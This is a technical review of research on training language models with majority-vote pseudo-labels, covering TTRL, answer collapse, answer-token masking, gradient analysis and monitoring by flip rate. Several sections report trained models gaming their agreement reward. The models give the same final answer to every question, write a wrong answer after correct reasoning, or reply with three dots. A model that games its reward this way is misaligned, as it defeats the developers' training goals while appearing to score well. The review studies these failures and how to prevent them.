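Voting across drawings gives more accurate answers, which might make good pseudo-labels. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the voted answers using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The training set had 250 questions about bar charts, grouped and stacked bar charts, line charts and scatter plots. Another 100 questions, about pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, tested whether the effects carried over to other chart types.

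Three of the five training runs used the same set of generated charts, and the other two each used a set of their own. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a single answer and for a vote across eight drawings.

| Run | Trained chart types, single | Trained chart types, vote | Other chart types, single | Other chart types, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, first run | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
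| Set 1, second run | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| Set 1, third run | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Set 2 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Set 3 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

Voted accuracy fell in all five runs, both on the chart types used in training and on the other types. Single-answer accuracy rose slightly in two runs on the trained types but fell in all five on the others. After training, the model's answers about the other types agreed with one another more, even though they were less accurate.

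Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the loss to how errors are distributed. Training on the majority answer makes that answer more common whether or not it is right, so when it is wrong, the errors become more concentrated. The results for scatter plots fit this explanation only partly. The majority answer for these plots was often wrong from the start, but accuracy on them fell sharply on only two of the three sets, from between 20% and 32% to 6% or less. It hardly changed on the third.

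Wrong pseudo-labels are also unlikely to be the only cause. Accuracy fell most on pie charts and logarithmic axes, which had no pseudo-labels, so some of the damage may have come from fine-tuning on a small, narrow set of questions. CANON raised accuracy by almost 11 points on GPQA questions with a higher share of wrong labels. The majority answer was right on 62% of those questions, compared with about 70% of the chart questions before training.

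Kaya and colleagues had earlier reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method with ordinary photographs, though they used different models and combined the answers differently. Repeating the chart training with gold labels and the same settings would show how much of the loss came from the wrong pseudo-labels and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

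## What happens when a model is trained on a wrong agreed answer?

When a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes the model give it more often. If the developer then takes another vote, the wrong answer wins by a larger margin, and the next round of training makes it more frequent again. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of whichever answer won. With nine responses, the correct answer has a 27% chance of winning the first vote. If it loses, the wrong answer's probability rises to 75%, and the correct answer's chance of winning the next vote falls to 5%. If it loses again, the wrong answer's probability rises to 86%, and the correct answer's chance of winning falls to 0.5%.

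The same loop is useful when the model's most likely answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with that answer drives its probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct. The harm varied across experiments. In some, accuracy fell almost to zero, while in others voted answers worked nearly as well as gold labels.

### Rewarding agreement with the majority

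Much of the evidence comes from TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer without seeing the correct answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use these steps:

1. The model samples 64 responses to a question, and software finds the majority answer.
2. Software keeps 32 of the responses for training. Each earns a reward of 1 if it gives the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't.
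3. The learning algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Responses with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely.
4. The updated model samples new responses, and software takes a new vote.

If 24 of the 32 responses give the majority answer, the average reward is 0.75, so those 24 score +0.25 and the other eight score −0.75. (GRPO also divides the scores by their spread, which doesn't change their signs.) If all 32 agree, they all score 0 and the question stops affecting training, even if the answer is wrong.

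TTRL often raises accuracy a great deal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. But the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME 2024.

### Collapse onto a single answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward but trained for longer and on larger sets of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets and tested it on problems from other competitions, where accuracy peaked at about twice its starting level. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with gold labels. After 400 to 600 steps, accuracy began to fall and the reward suddenly jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

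A model that ignores the question and always gives the same answer agrees with itself every time, so it earns the highest possible reward. Accuracy collapsed on the easier MATH problems when training went beyond two passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar sharp declines for three Qwen models trained on MATH.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with a majority-vote reward and eight responses per problem. Over the last 50 steps, nearly every response ended in "1". Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which matches the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. The maximum was apparently 2, with one point for matching the majority and one for a readable answer.

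Sometimes the model still reasoned correctly but gave a wrong final answer. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, it correctly worked out that the answer was −5/3 and then wrote 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a similar case from training on science questions. Qwen2.5-3B calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer, and it earned the full reward because all its other responses also ended in 0.

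Training strengthens a wrong answer to one question in the opening example, but in these collapses one answer spreads across all the questions. Ye and colleagues explain the spread with a simplified model of the network, in which each possible answer's logit includes a number that is the same for every question. When "1" wins a vote on one question, training raises the number for "1", which makes "1" slightly more likely on every question. It then wins more votes, and each win raises the number further.

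Changing the final answer is also the least penalized way to increase agreement. Training penalizes drift from the original model, and the penalty adds up over every token that changes, but the answer takes up only a few tokens. Ye and colleagues found that the probabilities of answer tokens drifted sharply from the original model's, while those of reasoning tokens moved much more slowly.

A stronger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, delayed the problem. Its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1% by the end of ten passes. Results were worse when Ye and colleagues replaced the vote with each of three reward models that score the reasoning. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base then fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within roughly 40 steps.

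### Masking the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues' remedy, OM-GRPO, still computes the reward from agreement but excludes the tokens inside the final answer box from the update. The reward makes only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer more or less likely, so the model can increase agreement only by changing the reasoning that leads to the answer.

The method also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with the share of responses that give the same answer. To estimate that share better, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer based on each pair. These extra answers count towards the share but do not become training examples.

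The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Before (%) | Majority vote (%) | OM-GRPO (%) | Gold labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

When majority-vote training collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported its best checkpoint, so the table understates the difference at the end of training. Removing only the mask brought the collapse back. Training was still safe from collapse when a quarter of the usual update reached the answer tokens, but it collapsed rapidly when three quarters did.

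Masking prevents the shortcut of giving every question the same answer, but it does not correct a wrong vote. Reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer still gets a higher reward than reasoning that leads to an unpopular right one.

A related shortcut appeared when Ye and colleagues trained a model on writing tasks and rewarded it for being confident in the words of its answer. Without the mask, the model soon answered nearly every request with three dots. It kept writing real responses when the mask was used, and its scores recovered after an initial drop.

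### Losses that the average hides

Wrong votes can also harm a model without a visible collapse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual problems through TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. Only 0.7% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6% that the models could initially solve.

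The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, got worse on the most problems. Its accuracy fell on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, but its average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the problems. These categories count improvement on problems a model could already solve as stability rather than learning, so they make the balance look worse than it was. The rising averages show that such improvement outweighed the losses.

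On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues found that problems rarely recovered after that. This is the loop from the opening example, with a separate wrong answer taking over on each problem.

### Why wrong votes can do little harm

One explanation of TTRL treats each question separately. He, Zuo and colleagues, who include several of TTRL's creators, support this explanation in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026). (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) As Wilson, Huang and Huang summarize it in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, a vote returns the answer the model already prefers, so training can strengthen that preference but can't add information about which answer is correct.

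Some results don't fit that explanation. TTRL raised the accuracy of a 64-response vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the majority answers had improved. Wilson and colleagues saw a similar effect on hard problems outside their training data. Of 66 problems on which the majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority afterward, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone.

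They argue that this happens because a reinforcement learning step adds up the changes computed from a whole batch of questions and applies the sum to one shared set of weights. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question, and the rest came from the other questions.

A wrong label has little effect on its own question unless other wrong labels push the model the same way. Wilson and colleagues examined 76 questions from the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base where the majority answer was wrong. They estimate that the update from the whole batch still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

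### Shrinkage and misdirection

An update is a long list of changes to the model's weights, which has a size and a direction. Wilson and colleagues split the update from voted labels into a part that points the same way as the update from gold labels and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\kappa)\,G_{\text{gold}}+M$$

Here *G*_vote and *G*_gold are the two updates. The number κ measures shrinkage, the share of the gold update that is missing, which slows learning without changing its direction. *M* is misdirection, a change that the gold labels would not have produced, which moves the model in a different direction.

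Randomly flipping gold rewards shrinks the expected update but doesn't change its direction. If 20% are flipped, the right and wrong rewards partly cancel, leaving the expected update at 60% of its original size. The update from any one batch will still be somewhat off in direction by chance, but this matters less as the batch grows.

Suppose each wrong label adds an error of size 1. The sum of 64 such errors has a size of about 8, the square root of 64, if they point in random directions, and 64 if they all point the same way. With four times as many questions, the random errors add up to about 16, while the part of the gold signal that the questions share becomes four times as large. Larger batches therefore make random errors less important, however common they are, but not shared errors, which grow as fast as the signal.

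Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as those from a random reward. At step 20 of training, the update from majority voting delivered 98% of the gold update and pointed 14 degrees away from it.

### Which kinds of error cancel

To compare directions, Wilson and colleagues use the cosine between two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two gold updates from different questions don't fully agree either, so the researchers divide out this variation:

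$$c=\frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

They split the questions into two halves. *X* is the cosine between the voted update from one half and the gold update from the other, *Y* is the cosine between the two halves' gold updates, and *Z* is the cosine between their voted updates. Dividing *X* by √(*Y* × *Z*) estimates how closely the voted and gold updates would agree with an unlimited number of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or 0.997. The result can be slightly above 1 because *X*, *Y* and *Z* are themselves estimates.

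All the rows below use the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Source of the reward | Responses with a wrong reward (%) | Estimated cosine with gold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 | 0.989 to 1.006 |
| Reward model | – | 0.982 | 0.974 to 0.991 |
| Gold labels, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.011 | 0.969 to 1.059 |
| Gold labels, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4 | 0.287 | 0.249 to 0.323 |
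| Gold labels, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4 | −0.129 | −0.160 to −0.084 |

The length rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. This did far more harm than random flips at the same error rate because it favored short responses on every question. At a 31% error rate, the update pointed slightly away from the gold update. The reward model also had preferences that applied across questions, but its shortfall was small.

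The comparison leaves out questions whose responses were all right or all wrong, because gold labels give no signal on them. But a vote can reward a wrong answer even when no response is correct. When Wilson and colleagues included these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the gold update. The 0.997 result is therefore weakest as evidence about the hardest questions, where wrong votes are most common.

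### Gold training still ended ahead

Training on votes produced a worse model than training on gold labels, even though the updates at each step were similar. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base once with gold labels and once with votes, using the same problems in the same order. After 20 steps, single-response accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 26.2 points with gold labels and 23.7 points with votes. The accuracy of a 64-response vote rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with gold labels, but only to 77.2% with votes.

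Voted training mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more reliably, as in ScPO, while gold labels also changed which answer had the majority. Part of the difference may come from errors that accumulate. The errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold updates. That similarity is small, but over nine steps the total error grew slightly faster than it would have with unrelated errors.

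### Why some runs collapse and others improve

These findings are compatible if wrong votes begin as scattered errors and later become shared ones. Early in training, a model's mistakes on different questions have little in common, so they largely cancel. Once the model begins to favor "1" on every question, the wrong votes all push it toward that answer, and a larger batch no longer helps. Wilson and colleagues' runs ended before any collapse, so the runs can't show whether errors become aligned in this way.

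Their runs were also short and never repeated a question. They lasted 26 steps and drew at most 6,656 problems from a set of 29,000. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, went through the same 7,500 problems six to ten times, and Zuo and colleagues went 80 times through the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Repetition lets a wrong vote push the model in the same direction many times, which may explain the losses that Lin and colleagues found on individual problems.

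A model can collapse without seeing repeated questions, however. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step, so the decline on DAPO began after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, before the end of the first pass. Their small batches may have contributed. When Wilson and colleagues measured other models, the signal shared across questions was stronger than the part specific to each question only in batches of more than about 37 to 66 questions.

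Repeating a very small set of problems can prevent a general collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy leveled off and stayed there. They suggest that the model quickly settled on an answer to each problem, and once its votes were unanimous it had nothing more to learn. With a large set, the model keeps encountering questions it hasn't settled, so it can still gain by making its answers more uniform.

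### What this means for DPO on fixed pairs

Most of this evidence comes from online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new responses and votes during training. A developer who builds a set of preference pairs once and trains on it with DPO takes only one vote per question. A wrong pair still teaches the wrong answer, but that answer can't win a later vote and create more wrong pairs. Applying the findings above to fixed pairs is therefore an inference.

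The closest test used reinforcement learning with fixed labels. Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes with the original model and kept those answers throughout training. Training was much more stable than with continually updated votes, and accuracy was similar. Fixed labels may slow learning, though. When Wilson and colleagues relabeled the responses at step 20 with the original model's majority answers, the labels were nearly as accurate as the current ones but delivered only 63% of the gold update, compared with 98% for the current labels.

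The feedback loop returns if the developer samples new responses and builds new pairs after each round, as in ScPO. One run of PC-Dr.DPO, which also does this, ended in near-unanimous wrong answers. Fixed labels can also do harm, since fine-tuning on voted answers to 250 chart questions lowered the accuracy of the voted answers in every run.

DPO also updates shared parameters from batches of examples, so unrelated errors should partly cancel. But it gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. If most of the data teaches the model to prefer correct answers, it may keep ranking the mislabeled pairs this way, and their influence could grow. None of these experiments measured this effect.

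The length-rule result suggests a risk in choosing references by average similarity. A similarity measure that favors long responses or stock phrases does so on every prompt, so its mistakes are likely to push the model in the same direction. CM-Align creates another kind of shared error, because one wrong English reference can produce wrong pairs for the same question in all five languages. Both risks follow from Wilson and colleagues' argument, but their experiments used only mathematics and tested neither.

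### Watching the vote during training

A high vote share is a poor alarm, because it rises as a model collapses. Lin and colleagues instead monitor the flip rate, the fraction of recent steps in which a question's majority answer changed. If it changed in three of the last ten steps, the flip rate is 30%. In their experiments, the flip rate usually rose early, while right and wrong answers were still competing, and fell before accuracy did. Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses it in three ways:

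- **Smaller rewards:** While the majority answer keeps changing, the reward for matching it is lower.
- **Protection for minority answers:** During the same period, any other answer with at least about a quarter of the votes earns a small reward.
- **Skipped updates:** If a question's majority answer used to change but now has a consistently high vote share, training skips the question some of the time.

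The method needs no gold labels, but it also cannot determine whether the prevailing answer is correct. The rule for skipping updates applies equally when the correct answer has overtaken a wrong one.

On four mathematics tests, TTRL-Guard averaged 29.2% accuracy with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 24.1% for TTRL. The averages were 45.5% and 42.3% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 59.7% and 57.6% with Qwen3-4B. The Llama model got worse on 28.0% of problems with TTRL-Guard, compared with 60.2% with TTRL. In Gkountouras and colleagues' comparison on AMC, however, TTRL-Guard did barely better than TTRL.

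SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, rewards a majority answer only when the consensus is strong, and it also labels some answers as wrong. The consensus requirement keeps the model from committing early to an answer with weak support, and the negative labels give it something to learn when no answer deserves a positive label. The requirement can't filter out a wrong answer that nearly all the responses share, and the experiments with ScPO and self-distillation showed that strict thresholds can also discard too many useful questions.

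Measuring accuracy on a few problems with gold labels would detect a collapse more directly. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other tests was also close to its best. They also delayed the collapse without labels by training only on the one-third of problems with the highest vote shares. The model kept improving through three passes and performed about as well as one trained with gold labels on the full set.

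Outside evidence can also keep a wrong answer from being rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses tools to check popular answers, so a common but false answer is not necessarily chosen as the reference.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, recommend against training for consistency alone. They are mainly concerned with consistency across related prompts, such as paraphrases of a question, rather than votes on one prompt, but the danger is similar. A model can avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that its answers are useless. They therefore suggest adding consistency to an ordinary training objective:

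$$\max_\theta\;\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,C(\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is an objective such as helpfulness, *C* measures consistency, and λ sets how much consistency counts. A model that answered "1" to everything would be perfectly consistent but score badly on helpfulness. Alternatively, a developer could train for consistency at the end, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

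Pres and colleagues propose this but did not test it on majority-vote training. The helpfulness objective would also need a reliable source of rewards, and the reward models in Ye and colleagues' experiments led to a faster collapse than the vote did. A drift penalty may not be enough either, since Ye and colleagues used one and the model still learned to answer "1".
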